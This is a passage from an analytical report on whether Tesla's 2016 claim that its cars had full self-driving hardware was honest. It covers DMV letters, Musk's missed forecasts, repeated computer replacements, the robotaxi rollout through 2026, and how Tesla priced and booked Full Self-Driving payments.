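The ratios are only roughly comparable. Waymo simulates what the car would have done if its driver had not grabbed the wheel, and reports only the cases that would have been unsafe. Tesla's zeros do not mean that it did no testing, because the California DMV does not require companies to report tests in other states, on private tracks, in simulation or below Level 3.

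Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, set out a serious defence of the company's approach in a letter to the DMV, which Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years* reproduces. No other company in the state's testing program had hundreds of thousands of customers' cars on the road. Tesla ran unfinished software in the background on those cars, in "shadow mode", and collected billions of miles of data. Electrek's writer found the 12.2 miles Tesla reported disappointing but said he was a fan of the method.

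Shadow mode is a good way to find out what roads are like and where the software disagrees with human drivers. It is a weaker test of whether a car can drive, because the human's steering corrects every error before it has consequences. It also can't show whether the hardware statement was true. Software running in a customer's car has to fit on that car's computer, so Tesla could learn that its current software was not good enough, but not how powerful a computer the finished software would need.

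The 2016 figures matter most for the first buyers. In October 2016 Tesla's prototypes needed help every three miles. In March 2021 Tesla told the DMV that the system could move to a higher level of automation only once drivers had to intervene about once in one or two million miles. Unfinished software explains that gap, so the gap is not evidence that the cameras were inadequate. But the engineers would have had to estimate, from a system that failed every few minutes, how much computing power a system hundreds of thousands of times more reliable would use. They could have made a guess, perhaps an intelligent one, but it is hard to see how they could have known.

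Tesla reported no autonomous driving on California's public roads for 2017. This matters for the cross-country statement because Musk was still forecasting the drive for that year, and it was to start in Los Angeles. Tesla may have practised in other states, or in California with software that it classed as driver assistance. In October 2018, the DMV asked Tesla why it had sent no report although it held several testing permits, according to *Tesla's FSD development (or lack of)*, a car owners' forum thread that summarizes released emails. Tesla was still selling the original package that month.

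### The computer of April 2019

The best evidence of Tesla's sincerity is the computer it presented to investors in April 2019. Tesla had designed the chip itself, which takes years and is expensive. For the same event, it recorded the 12.2-mile drive without a disengagement on streets and highways around its Palo Alto headquarters. The drive was a clear improvement on 2016, though it was one run on one route.

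Pete Bannon, who led the design, told the investors that the work had begun in early 2016. So when Tesla announced in October 2016 that its cars had the hardware they needed, it had already been working for months on a replacement for their computer.

Tesla may only have wanted a cheaper and more efficient computer than the ones it bought from the chipmaker Nvidia, and a carmaker has to start designing chips three years before it sells the cars that use them. But if Tesla expected self-driving to need more computing power than it could buy, the flat statement on its website conflicted with its own plans from the first day. The new computer had two chips so that one could keep working if the other failed, which is close to what Ockerse reportedly wanted in 2015.

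Musk's repeated public commitments are weaker evidence of sincerity than the chip. He staked his reputation on a series of dates, which someone cautiously committing fraud would avoid, and he missed them. But the forecasts required no investment, and they helped sell the cars.

### What Tesla told the DMV

The California DMV began pressing Tesla for details of its software in late 2019 and reminded the company that it had no permit to deploy self-driving cars in the state, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The transparency website PlainSite published Tesla's answers in March 2021.

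In November 2020 Tesla told the DMV that the test version of its city-driving software could not recognize or respond to fixed objects and debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather or unmapped roads, among other things. That is a long list for a product that Tesla had started selling four years earlier as able to make whole journeys. On 28 December it added that neither Autopilot nor the FSD package was "an autonomous system" (Car and Driver, quoted in Gruber 2021). It also said that it did not expect "significant enhancements" that would shift responsibility for driving to the car, so the final release of city driving would still be Level 2. Ars Technica pointed out that in an interview the same month, Musk said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021.

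Critics took the letter as a confession, because city driving was the last undelivered item on Tesla's list of features. In the same letter, however, Tesla said it was developing "true autonomous features" and would release them once it had validated them and had the necessary permits. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* therefore found no contradiction, since in its view Tesla was delivering a supervised version first and meant to add the unsupervised one later. The letters do not prove that anyone lied, but by then Tesla knew that nothing on its order page would make the car drive itself, and it kept the hardware statement on its website.

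The most candid document is the memo, released by California DMV (2021), of the 9 March 2021 call in which CJ Moore corrected Musk's Level 5 forecast. Tesla then had 824 cars in the pilot, 753 of them driven by employees, and they had covered about 153,000 miles with the city-driving feature. Even without a single intervention, that was less than a sixth of the million miles Tesla wanted between interventions. Tesla could not say whether it would reach Level 5 by December, but said it would know well in advance when its software was getting close to Level 3. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) called the memo a rare window into how engineers squared Musk's expectations with regulators' concerns.

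Tesla also had a reason to sound modest in the letters, because a Level 2 system falls outside California's rules on testing self-driving cars. Stanford CIS (2021) argued that those rules should apply anyway, since Tesla was using selected customers much as other companies use test drivers. If Tesla chose the Level 2 label partly to avoid the rules, the letters are weaker evidence of what it privately expected. The mileage figures and the list of things the software could not handle do not depend on the label.

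All this correspondence was written after the 2016 to 2019 sales, so it is very indirect evidence of what anyone believed when LoSavio paid in 2017.

### The missing application

LoSavio's evidence that Tesla never applied to deploy a car above Level 2 in California is consistent with the DMV's April 2021 letter, which records Tesla's commitment to seek permits if it developed features above Level 2.

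The lack of an application to deploy the system in the early years does not show that Tesla never meant to seek approval, because companies don't apply to deploy systems that don't work yet. In early 2020, 64 companies could test in California with a safety driver, but only one held a permit even for driverless testing. The missing application does show that regulators were not holding up a finished product, and Tesla knew this. When Musk called approval the big unknown in April 2020, he left out the larger question of whether the software would work.

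### What other companies forecast

Tesla was not alone in its optimism. Three other companies made forecasts at about the same time:

| Company | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | July 2016: fully automated driving in a production car by 2021, with Intel and Mobileye | The car went on sale in 2021 with driver assistance. BMW first offered Level 3, in slow motorway traffic in Germany, in 2024 |
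| Ford | August 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford never launched it, and closed its self-driving partner Argo AI with Volkswagen in 2022 |
| General Motors | November 2017: a large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch in 2019, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024 |

These failures make it more believable that Musk was sincere, since large companies with experienced engineers were also too optimistic. Cruise was wrong even with hundreds of thousands of test miles. But BMW and Ford gave themselves about five years, while Musk gave himself little more than one for the cross-country drive. The New York Times noted that Google, Toyota and Nissan had been much less optimistic in public in late 2015.

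The more important difference is that Tesla charged private drivers in 2016 for a self-driving feature to come later. Ford and General Motors planned to run fleets, and BMW was talking about a future model. None of them sold such a feature to private drivers in advance that year, so their shareholders bore most of the cost of their mistakes. A company that takes customers' money based on a forecast should have better grounds for that forecast than a company that only announces a plan.

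### Which tests the evidence can decide

The evidence does not show that Tesla lied about the hardware. Nobody has produced a document in which Musk, or anyone else responsible for the statement, said that the equipment would not be enough. The chip, the pilot and the money spent all suggest that Musk believed the cars would drive themselves, so the charge that Tesla never intended to deliver is very probably false. Under the stricter test that Ayres and Klass proposed, the question is whether Tesla knew that its chances of delivering were worse than it implied. That remains open, especially for the 2018 sales.

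The possibility that Tesla was indifferent to the truth is harder to dismiss. Musk apparently surprised his own engineers with the claim, and Tesla left it unchanged after replacing the computer and after its own staff had corrected Musk's forecasts in communications with the DMV. Shashua, who knew Tesla as a supplier, said of the company that "Truth is not necessarily their end goal". He meant it indulgently, and he had a rival business. Still, one would expect this pattern if nobody was responsible for checking the claim against the engineering. The evidence is stronger for 2019 and later than for the first weeks, when the claim was new and Musk may have been carried away.

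The tests that depend on evidence are easier to apply. The public evidence from October 2016 consists of a prototype that needed help every three miles, a mapped route, and a dispute among the engineers about sensors. Unless Tesla has much better unreleased studies, it failed the FTC's reasonable-basis rule on the day of the announcement. It probably also lacked the reasonable grounds that would protect it from a charge of negligent misrepresentation if the hardware proves inadequate.

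## What was promised and what was delivered

A claim of negligent misrepresentation fails if the statement was true, even if the evidence for it was poor. So it matters whether the equipment Tesla sold in 2016 was ever enough for a car to drive itself. Anyone who can forgive Tesla for being late but not for failing to deliver would also judge it by what happened to the cars.

### What counts as delivery

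Musk's forecasts are hard to judge because he and Tesla have used several descriptions of success that sound alike. Software is "feature complete" when it has some version of every planned function, even if those functions work badly. It is on "wide release" when everyone in a region who has paid for it can use it. It is "unsupervised" when nobody has to watch the road. In November 2022 Tesla opened its city-driving software to every North American owner who had bought the FSD package. That was a wide release of arguably feature-complete software, but drivers still had to watch the road the whole time.

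Musk sometimes distinguished between these targets. In April 2019 he told investors that the cars would be feature complete by the end of the year and would need no oversight by the second quarter of 2020. But that February he had described a feature-complete car as one that would find its owner in a parking lot and drive to the destination "without an intervention". In January 2020 he said the term meant only that the car had some chance of getting from home to work without an intervention. A car that needed intervention on nine trips out of ten would meet that definition. It seems fair to judge his forecast by the meaning he gave when he made it.

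Whether a Tesla drives unsupervised also depends on who is operating it, and where. In June 2025 a new Model Y drove itself, with nobody inside, about fifteen miles from Tesla's Texas factory to the buyer's apartment complex. Tesla was responsible for the car during the trip and had chosen the route. On delivery, Tesla switched the software back to the supervised version, which required the new owner to watch the road.

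### The forecasts and their dates

Between January 2016 and April 2019 Musk made at least ten dated forecasts about self-driving, and all ten failed. Three of them were about the same cross-country demonstration, so there were fewer than ten separate failures. The table also includes three promises from Tesla's website and order page.

| Promise | Due | What existed then | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
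| A car that comes when called from across the country, charging itself on the way (Musk, January 2016) | January 2018 | Summon, which moved a parked car at low speed | Summon still works only over short distances |
| "Complete autonomy" in under two years, with regulators needing at least another year (Musk, June 2016) | Mid-2018, or 2019 with approval | Supervised cruise control and lane steering | Supervised driving on nearly all roads |
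| Enhanced Autopilot (order page, October 2016) | December 2016 | No general release | Tesla delivered the main features by October 2018 |
| Los Angeles to New York without a touch (Musk, October 2016 and April 2017) | End of 2017 | No drive | An owner has reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip |
| Details of the Tesla Network, through which owners could hire out their cars (website, 2016) | 2017 | No details | Tesla says owners can add their cars in 2027 |
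| Sleeping at the wheel (Musk, spring 2017) | About spring 2019 | Supervised highway driving | Drivers must still watch the road |
| A coast-to-coast drive in three months, or six "at the outside" (Musk, February 2018) | August 2018 | No drive | As above |
| Self-driving in "all modes of driving" (Musk, March 2018) | End of 2019 | No city driving on general release | Nearly all roads, supervised |
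| Full self-driving as "a generalized solution" (Musk, November 2018) | 2019 | Highway features, supervised | Customers' cars do not have it |
| "Feature complete" (Musk, February 2019) | End of 2019 | Highway driving, parking and Summon | Most functions exist, supervised |
| Driving on city streets (order page, February 2019) | End of 2019 | No general release | All North American buyers have had it since November 2022, supervised |
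| Over a million robotaxis (Musk, April 2019) | 2020 | None | Texas has 1,958 Tesla robotaxis on its register |

Musk became more confident as he missed more deadlines, though missing them would normally make a forecaster less sure. In October 2016 he called the cross-country drive a goal that he felt "pretty good about". In February 2018 he said Tesla "could probably" do it within months. A year later he said he was certain about feature completeness, calling it "not a question mark", and in April 2019 he promised robotaxis "next year for sure".

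Musk's forecasts were more accurate when they were narrower and had near dates. In August 2022 he said he hoped to have self-driving in wide release in the United States by the end of the year, and Tesla opened the supervised software to all its North American buyers that November. In January 2025 he said that a paid robotaxi service would start in Austin in June. The service started that month, but with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat, although Musk had spoken of "unsupervised" driving.

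The forecast of a cross-country drive has come closest to being met. At the end of 2025 an owner reported that his Model 3 had driven from Los Angeles to South Carolina on the supervised software without needing him to take over. That is impressive, but it came eight years late, in a car with a much newer computer and with a driver watching throughout. Musk had also forecast in 2016 that the car would charge itself.

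Musk imagined a million robotaxis so soon because he expected a software update to turn customers' Teslas already on the road into taxis. By 4 December 2026 Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis on the Texas register, about 0.2 percent of a million, and some of those may not have been carrying passengers. Adding the fleets in Florida and California would not bring the total much closer to a million. None of these robotaxis is a customer's car earning money for its owner, as Tesla had described on its website when LoSavio ordered his car.

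### LoSavio's car

A Model S ordered in early 2017 came with Hardware 2 (HW2), the computer and sensors Tesla had announced the previous October. In January and February Tesla gave these cars cruise control and lane steering, which worked only up to 45 miles an hour on local roads. In March their features caught up with those of Teslas with older hardware.

Navigate on Autopilot, the main feature of Enhanced Autopilot, arrived in October 2018. It guided the car along highways from on-ramp to off-ramp, but at first the driver had to confirm each lane change with the turn-signal stalk. An update in April 2019 made that step optional, and Consumer Reports found the automatic version "far less competent" than a human driver. So LoSavio's $5,000 bought roughly what Tesla had described, although the most important part came 22 months later than expected.

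His other $3,000 bought much less. Tesla began testing city driving with a small group of owners in October 2020. By September 2022, the month the buyers' lawsuit began, it had 160,000 testers in the United States and Canada, and owners needed a high safety score, which Tesla calculated from their driving, to join them. Tesla opened the software to every North American buyer in November 2022. A buyer who paid in early 2017 and never became a tester therefore waited more than five years to use city driving, and then he had to supervise it.

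Tesla's current software performs most of the functions on the January 2017 page, including city driving, parking and fetching the car across a parking lot. But a driver must still supervise it, and the package counted as self-driving only because Tesla promised that no supervision would be needed. A buyer could object that a car he has to watch all the way to work saves him some effort but no time.

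The city-driving software also needed a better computer than HW2. Tesla had promised a free replacement to people who bought the FSD package, so LoSavio's order entitled him to one. The replacement allowed a car like his to run the supervised software, but Musk said in April 2026 that it could not support unsupervised driving either. Tesla now expects unsupervised driving to reach its customers in the second quarter of 2027. By then, a car ordered in early 2017 will be about ten years old and will need a third computer.

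### Three generations of computer

In August 2017, ten months after saying that its cars had everything they needed, Tesla began fitting a version of the hardware usually called HW2.5, with an upgraded processor and some backup systems. Tesla told Electrek at the time that it still expected the original HW2 to be enough, and that it would upgrade customers at no cost in the unlikely event that it was not. This assurance is to Tesla's credit, and it is much closer to an honest description of the risk than anything on the Autopilot page. But Tesla did not add it to the hardware statement that buyers read.

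In mid-October 2018, days before Tesla withdrew the original package, Musk wrote on Twitter that all new cars would have a new computer in about six months. He said it would replace the old one without any change to the sensors, and that people who had ordered the FSD package would get it free. Tesla began installing it in those customers' cars around the end of 2019.

Tesla began fitting Hardware 3 (HW3) to the Model S and Model X in March 2019 and to the Model 3 in April, so accounts differ on which month HW3 started. The end date also varies by model, because Tesla began fitting Hardware 4 (HW4), which it now calls AI4, in January 2023 but kept HW3 in some models until later that year.

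| Computer | In new cars | What Tesla or Musk said about it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW2 and HW2.5 | October 2016 to spring 2019 | It was Level 5 hardware | Tesla replaced it for people who had bought the FSD package |
| HW3 | Spring 2019 to 2023 | Only the software needed to improve | In 2026 Musk said it could not support unsupervised driving |
| HW4 (AI4) | From January 2023 | It is enough for driving much more safely than a human | It drives Tesla's Model Y robotaxis, but customers must still supervise |

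Tesla's decision to replace HW2 is strong evidence that its 2016 hardware statement was false. Tesla never released the city-driving software for HW2 cars, and it paid for new computers so that owners of those cars could get it. It would hardly have paid for them if the old computers had been good enough.

On 29 January 2025, Musk clearly conceded for the first time that Tesla would have to upgrade HW3 for people who had bought Full Self-Driving. He said so on a call about Tesla's results for the last quarter of 2024, and court papers date the concession to 2024.

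In April 2026 Musk went further, saying that HW3 had only an eighth of HW4's memory bandwidth and proposing small factories to fit new computers and cameras to the older cars. The cameras matter because in 2018 he had said the sensors could stay. The original cameras may have been adequate in themselves, but HW4 cars have higher-resolution ones, and by late 2024 Tesla was writing its software for their images. An owner who was told in 2016 that his car had the necessary cameras would now need new ones as well as a new computer.

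Tesla has since become vaguer. *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (Haberler, 2026) reported that the company gave no timetable or commitment for the upgrades at its July 2026 earnings call. Musk pointed to computers still in development instead of HW4. In October, shareholders submitted a question asking when HW3 owners would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it ranked fifth by the number of shares behind it. Tesla's head of investor relations read out nine questions, some of them ranked lower, but skipped this one.

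### The flaw in HW3

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk gave a new explanation for HW3's failure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷*, 2026). He said Tesla had designed HW3 to have about a third of AI4's memory bandwidth, but in practice it has about an eighth. He blamed another company's component design, which Tesla used in the chip's network controller, and likened the problem to a hardware defect. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla discovered the problem. About four million cars have the chip.

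Memory bandwidth is how fast a computer can move data between its memory and its processor. Tesla's driving software is a neural network, a program made up mostly of numbers learned from examples, and the computer has to read many of those numbers each time it analyses new camera images. In 2019 Tesla gave HW3's bandwidth as 68 gigabytes a second for each chip. The figure for AI4 is 224. If HW3 has only an eighth of AI4's bandwidth, it has 28 gigabytes a second, which by IT之家's calculation is about 40 percent of the figure Tesla gave.

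A faster processor does not help if memory cannot supply data quickly enough. If the computer had to read the whole network thirty times a second, the network could be no larger than about 0.9 gigabytes at 28 gigabytes a second, about 2.3 at 68, and about 7.5 at 224. These figures are only illustrative, because real systems reuse some data and avoid some reading.

This explanation helps Tesla in one way, because in 2019 the company may honestly have thought the chip in its cars was more than twice as good, by this measure, as it really was. If so, its claim that the cars needed only better software was wrong partly because of a hidden fault.

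The explanation also creates a problem for Tesla, because its engineers spent years fitting ever larger networks onto HW3, and it is hard to believe they didn't notice memory running at 40 percent of its stated speed. If they found out in 2020 or 2021, Tesla kept the hardware statement on its website for several years while knowing about a defect directly relevant to it. The date of discovery therefore matters more than the defect, and Musk did not give it.

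The explanation also doesn't establish that HW3 would have been enough without the flaw. Tesla had previously blamed the shortfall on self-driving needing more computing than it expected, and both causes may have contributed. *Chipfehler* (Schilling, 2026), an article on the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, called the flaw Musk's "supposed" reason in its headline. The flaw has no bearing on cars sold before spring 2019, which had Nvidia computers.

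At the same meeting, an owner asked whether HW3 owners could transfer the FSD package to a new car and get a discount. Musk said yes, but gave no amount, date or conditions, according to 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). He also gave no news of the small factories. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) mentions v14 Lite, the reduced version of the software that Tesla made for HW3 cars, and possible lawsuits over the flaw. Owners would have to buy another Tesla to use the discount, which they would not have to do if Tesla put a working computer in their old car.

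### Where things stand in December 2026

Tesla began sending version 15 of its software to North American customers on 21 November 2026. *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Tesla told them the new version was 25 times better than the last at handling critical safety situations. Drivers must still watch the road, even in a new car with HW4.

On the October earnings call Ashok Elluswamy, who now heads Tesla's AI work, said the software in its robotaxis would come to customers' cars as part of version 15, "somewhere around Q2 next year". Tesla's record is a reason to doubt the date. In June 2016 Musk thought complete autonomy was less than two years away, which meant by mid-2018. Ten years later the expected date was mid-2027, about nine years after the one he had predicted. But Elluswamy has better grounds for his prediction than Musk had in 2016, because the software he was describing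 already drives cars with nobody in them.

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 and began running some cars without an employee on board in January 2026. It spread to Dallas and Houston in April, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. The service areas range from 24 square miles in Tampa to 690 in Austin. Every car in the San Francisco Bay Area service still has a safety driver.

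Some of the robotaxis are ordinary Model Ys, and others are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. In November Tesla started inviting some customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, at a starting price of $29,990 plus $299 a month for the self-driving software. It planned to sell a few in December, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). The owner of a car without a steering wheel cannot supervise it as Tesla's other customers must. If these sales go ahead, the first private owners of an unsupervised Tesla will be people who bought a new car in 2026, rather than those who paid for the feature in 2016.

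It is too early to say how safe the service is. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles unsupervised. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong in a given number of miles, the true failure rate could still be as high as three failures in that distance. So even if the robotaxis had driven two million miles without a failure, the true rate could be as high as one every 670,000 miles or so. That would fall short of the standard Tesla gave the DMV, which was one failure every one or two million miles.

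In January 2026 Electrek estimated from official crash reports that Tesla's robotaxi fleet crashed about once every 55,000 miles, compared with roughly once every 200,000 miles for human drivers if minor crashes are included. That estimate comes from the early months of a small service, and the newer software may be much better. But in 2016 Tesla said it believed self-driving would be at least twice as safe as the average driver, and the public evidence does not yet support that.

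### Whether the robotaxis vindicate the 2016 claim

Tesla's robotaxis now carry passengers around eight cities using eight cameras and no lidar, which critics had said a car needed to drive itself. They also don't use the radar or ultrasonic sensors that Tesla listed in 2016 and has since removed from its new cars. Musk therefore appears to have been largely right on the most disputed engineering question of the time, which gives Tesla's defenders an argument they didn't have a few years ago.

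This counts in Tesla's favour. It shows that the company was pursuing something possible and makes Musk's confidence in 2016 look less foolish. But he was selling a product, and the hardware statement covered the computer as well as the sensors. The Model Y robotaxis use HW4, and the Cybercab reportedly uses an updated version with more memory.

In 2016, Tesla told customers that its new cars had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves and lacked only the software. Ten years later, some Teslas do drive without human supervision. Like the 2016 cars, they use cameras and no lidar, but their computers are far more powerful. Tesla was right that a car could drive itself without lidar, and the critics who ridiculed the idea were wrong. But the cars it sold in 2016 still can't drive unsupervised.

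The robotaxis are also more limited than what Tesla described in 2016. They drive only in areas Tesla has chosen, which is Level 4, while Musk had spoken of Level 5. This matters less than the computer, since a customer in Austin who could sleep on the way to work would probably not complain that the car could not drive in Montana, though a customer in Montana might.

Even if Tesla fits the early buyers' cars with a computer and cameras that work, the hardware statement will still have been false, because the original hardware had to be replaced. But most buyers who still have their cars would probably mind the false statement much less.

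Buyers would have understood the hardware statement to mean that the car would drive itself with software Tesla supplied, during the years they might reasonably own it. Nobody can prove that HW2 will never be enough, since engineers keep finding ways to do more with less computing, but buyers were not expecting software that might arrive in 2035. Tesla knows more than anyone about running its software on these computers, and had a strong financial reason to make it work on them. It replaced HW2, and Musk now says that HW3 cannot do the job.

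## Who carried the financial risk

Customers normally pay in full only when they receive what they bought, as Fortune (2022) pointed out. Buyers of the FSD package paid the whole price when they took the car, so the cost of any delay in the software fell first on them. In June 2018 Electrek (2018) described them as lending Tesla $3,000 "for who knows how long". But a lender normally earns interest and can ask for the money back, whereas these buyers got a discount for paying early and a promise of software.

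### What the package cost

The table shows the US price of the full set of features when bought with a new car. The prices from April 2019 to April 2024 come from Armstrong's *Tesla FSD Cost and Price Increase History*.

| From | Price of the full set of features | Compared with the first buyers' $8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $8,000 ($5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for the FSD package) | |
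| February 2019 | $8,000 ($3,000 for basic Autopilot and $5,000 for the FSD package) | The same |
| April 2019 | $5,000, with basic Autopilot now included in the price of the car | $3,000 less |
| May 2019 | $6,000 | $2,000 less |
| August 2019 | $7,000 | $1,000 less |
| July 2020 | $8,000 | The same |
| October 2020 | $10,000 | $2,000 more |
| January 2022 | $12,000 | $4,000 more |
| September 2022 | $15,000 | $7,000 more |
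| September 2023 | $12,000 | $4,000 more |
| April 2024 | $8,000 | The same |
| February 2026 | Subscription only, at $99 a month | Not comparable |

Adding the original package after delivery cost $4,000 instead of $3,000. In June 2018 Tesla raised that to $5,000, and Electrek found that existing owners were seeing the new price too. Tesla then said it would honour the old price for them.

Tesla introduced the Full Self-Driving subscription in 2021. It cost between $99 and $199 a month in early 2022, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's FSD Subscription Unchanged While Package Price Increases*. Tesla halved the monthly price to $99 in April 2024, according to Nedelea's *Tesla Drops Full Self-Driving Price From $12,000 To $8,000* (2024). Drivers were still typically paying $99 in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

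Musk usually announced price rises in advance. In spring 2019 he said the price would go up substantially over time, starting on 1 May. TopSpeed (2019) expected a rise of about $3,000, but the first one was $1,000. In January 2022 he gave owners until the 17th to buy before the price reached $12,000. Hetzner (2022), in *Tesla fans start to doubt Elon Musk after latest price hike*, found that even devoted fans were losing patience. A deadline like this gives people a reason to buy at once, whatever state the software is in.

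### Whether early buyers came out ahead

Tesla's defenders can point to early buyers who paid less than later ones. In *Tesla FSD ("Full Self Driving") Price Going To $15,000* (2022), a CleanTechnica writer who had paid $6,000 in August 2019 calculated that a new buyer would soon have to pay $9,000 more. LoSavio paid $8,000 for his two packages in 2017, $7,000 less than a buyer in September 2022.

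Whether the original buyers got a better price for taking the risk depends on when the later buyers bought. In February 2019 a newcomer paid $8,000 for the full set of features, the same as LoSavio had paid two years earlier, so LoSavio got no discount for the risk. In April 2019 a newcomer paid only $5,000, though TopSpeed reported that Tesla had raised the price of its cars when it made Autopilot standard, so the real saving was smaller. In April 2024 the price fell back to $8,000, when supervised city driving worked from the first day. Somebody who had waited seven years therefore paid less than LoSavio after inflation and had taken no risk. The original buyers did better than people who bought outright between October 2020 and April 2024, and roughly the same as or worse than everyone else.

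A high list price is also weak evidence of what the package was worth. Fortune quoted an estimate by Troy Teslike, who analyses Tesla's sales, that the share of North American buyers choosing the package fell from over 50 percent in the third quarter of 2019 to 14 percent in early 2022. Owners also could not sell the package separately to profit from its rising price. InsideEVs explained that it stayed with the car, so an owner could only hope that a used-car buyer would pay more for it.

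It is fairer to judge the discount by what Tesla offered at the time. In 2017 a buyer could pay $3,000 at once or wait and pay $4,000 when the feature worked. For a buyer who expected the price to stay at $4,000, paying at once made sense only if he thought success was at least 75 percent likely, because 75 percent of $4,000 is $3,000. If he also expected to wait two years and could have earned 5 percent a year on his money, he needed to think success was about 83 percent likely. The discount was a good deal only for someone who was fairly sure that Tesla would deliver, and Tesla's flat statement that the car already had the hardware was likely to make buyers more confident.

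City driving did not reach buyers outside the test programme until November 2022. At 5 percent a year, $3,000 would have earned about $970 in interest by then, so the $1,000 discount Tesla offered in 2017 left almost nothing to compensate buyers for the risk that the feature might never come.

The comparison with the subscription price is more favorable to early buyers. At $99 a month, $3,000 pays for about 30 months. A 2017 buyer who still has his car has been able to use supervised city driving for about 48 months, which would have cost a subscriber at least $4,750. Even after lost interest, he is several hundred dollars ahead, provided he would have subscribed the whole time. But he first waited nearly 70 months, and he had paid for a car that needed no supervision. The only monthly price Tesla has set for unsupervised driving is the $299 it plans to charge Cybercab owners. If Tesla eventually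 delivers unsupervised driving to the early buyers, $3,000 will have been a bargain for those who still have their cars.

### How Tesla booked the money

A company records a payment as revenue only when it has delivered what the customer paid for. Until then the payment is deferred revenue, a liability, because the company still owes the customer the product. Tesla therefore had to estimate each quarter how much of its customers' Full Self-Driving payments it had earned.

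In its February 2017 letter to shareholders, Tesla (2017) said it had recognized "almost no new Autopilot-related revenue" in the last quarter of 2016 because it had delayed software updates until the next quarter. Tesla gave this as one reason for a fall in its profit margin on cars. On the letter's first page, it told shareholders that all the cars it was producing had the hardware needed for full self-driving.

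Tesla recognized revenue from Autopilot and full self-driving features "when functionality is delivered to the customer", according to *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies*, a note in its annual report for 2018. It spread revenue from internet connectivity and software updates evenly over the years it expected a customer to keep the car, or over the car's eight-year life. To divide a payment among the features, Tesla estimated what each would sell for separately, considering its development cost and the price of similar options elsewhere.

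Under this rule, Tesla should have held back all of the $3,000 that LoSavio paid in 2017, since the package did nothing yet. For a buyer in March 2019, it would have recognized as revenue the part of the $5,000 it assigned to working features such as highway navigation, and held back the part for city driving. Tesla has not published how it divided the price.

During 2018, Tesla's deferred revenue for these features, together with connectivity, updates and access to its charging network, grew from $476 million to $883 million. Tesla added $532 million and recognized $112 million as revenue. It expected to recognize another $327 million over the following year.

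The largest release of deferred revenue that Tesla linked to city driving came at the end of 2022. Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* (2023) reports that the company recognized $324 million because it had opened the test version to nearly all of the roughly 400,000 people in the United States and Canada who had bought the package. It still had nearly $1 billion in deferred revenue for the same customers. That is an average of about $810 recognized and $2,500 deferred per buyer, though buyers had paid very different prices.

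Tesla recognized smaller amounts of revenue when it released smaller features. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Self-Driving Software Is a Perpetual Revenue Letdown* (2024) linked higher revenue in early 2024 to a parking feature. In *特斯拉2025年第三季度更新* (2025), a Chinese site's copy of Tesla's results for the third quarter of 2025, the company says it recognized one-time revenue a year earlier for releases on its Cybertruck pickup and for "Actually Smart Summon". Tesla had first advertised that kind of Summon in February 2019.

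### What the accounts say about delivery

In November 2022 Tesla's lawyers told the court that the company was fulfilling its promise with every update. Two months later Tesla told investors that it had just earned about a quarter of the money it had been holding for these customers and had yet to earn the rest. So Tesla did not think it had finished delivering what they had paid for, even though they all now had city driving.

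This helps the critics less than it first appears to. Tesla said it would recognize the remaining $1 billion "over time as software updates are delivered", and did not make this depend on the cars driving unsupervised. On that view, Tesla still owed its customers more software of the same kind, which is close to what its lawyers were arguing. The accounting note has since moved further in that direction. In 2018 Tesla listed "full self-driving" among the things it had sold, while its annual report for 2025 lists "access to our FSD (Supervised) features and their ongoing maintenance". The newer description does not mention any remaining obligation to give early customers a car that drives itself.

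The balance had reached $3.87 billion by the end of 2025, and Tesla expected to recognize $904 million of it within a year. It covers connectivity, free charging and ordinary updates as well as undelivered self-driving, though critics sometimes treat the whole sum as money for self-driving. Tesla does not separate these or say how much relates to people who bought between 2016 and 2018, so the figure can't show how much Tesla thinks it owes LoSavio.

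Accounting rules require a company to deliver a product before counting the payment as revenue, so waiting to count it is no admission of wrongdoing. If anything, the wait counts slightly in Tesla's favour, because the company had a reason to call the software finished as early as its auditors would allow and didn't do so for most of the money. Tesla lost $976 million in 2018, and counting the payments at once would have made the loss look smaller. The $324 million in deferred payments that it counted as revenue at the end of 2022 was about 8 percent of that quarter's operating profit.

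Tesla's forecasts in its accounts were also too optimistic. Bloomberg found that the company recognized $494 million of deferred revenue in the year to March 2024, after predicting $679 million, and that it had repeatedly fallen short of such forecasts. Musk had an obvious reason to exaggerate when he was selling cars, but Tesla had less obvious reason to overestimate a figure in a regulatory filing that anyone could check a year later. This is modest evidence that people inside the company expected to deliver sooner.

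Deferring the revenue in its accounts did not protect the buyers. Tesla did not have to keep their cash in a separate account and could spend it on anything. In 2018, when payments for software that did not exist were helping to cover Tesla's costs, its free cash flow (the money left after running the business and paying for factories and equipment) was minus $3 million. Had Tesla failed, buyers would probably have had to claim for the undelivered software alongside its other creditors.

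### What buyers could get back

The accounts also suggest that Tesla did not regard these payments as refundable. In 2018 it reclassified prepayments that customers could cancel without much penalty, such as those for maintenance plans, from deferred revenue to customer deposits. It kept the payments for full self-driving in deferred revenue.

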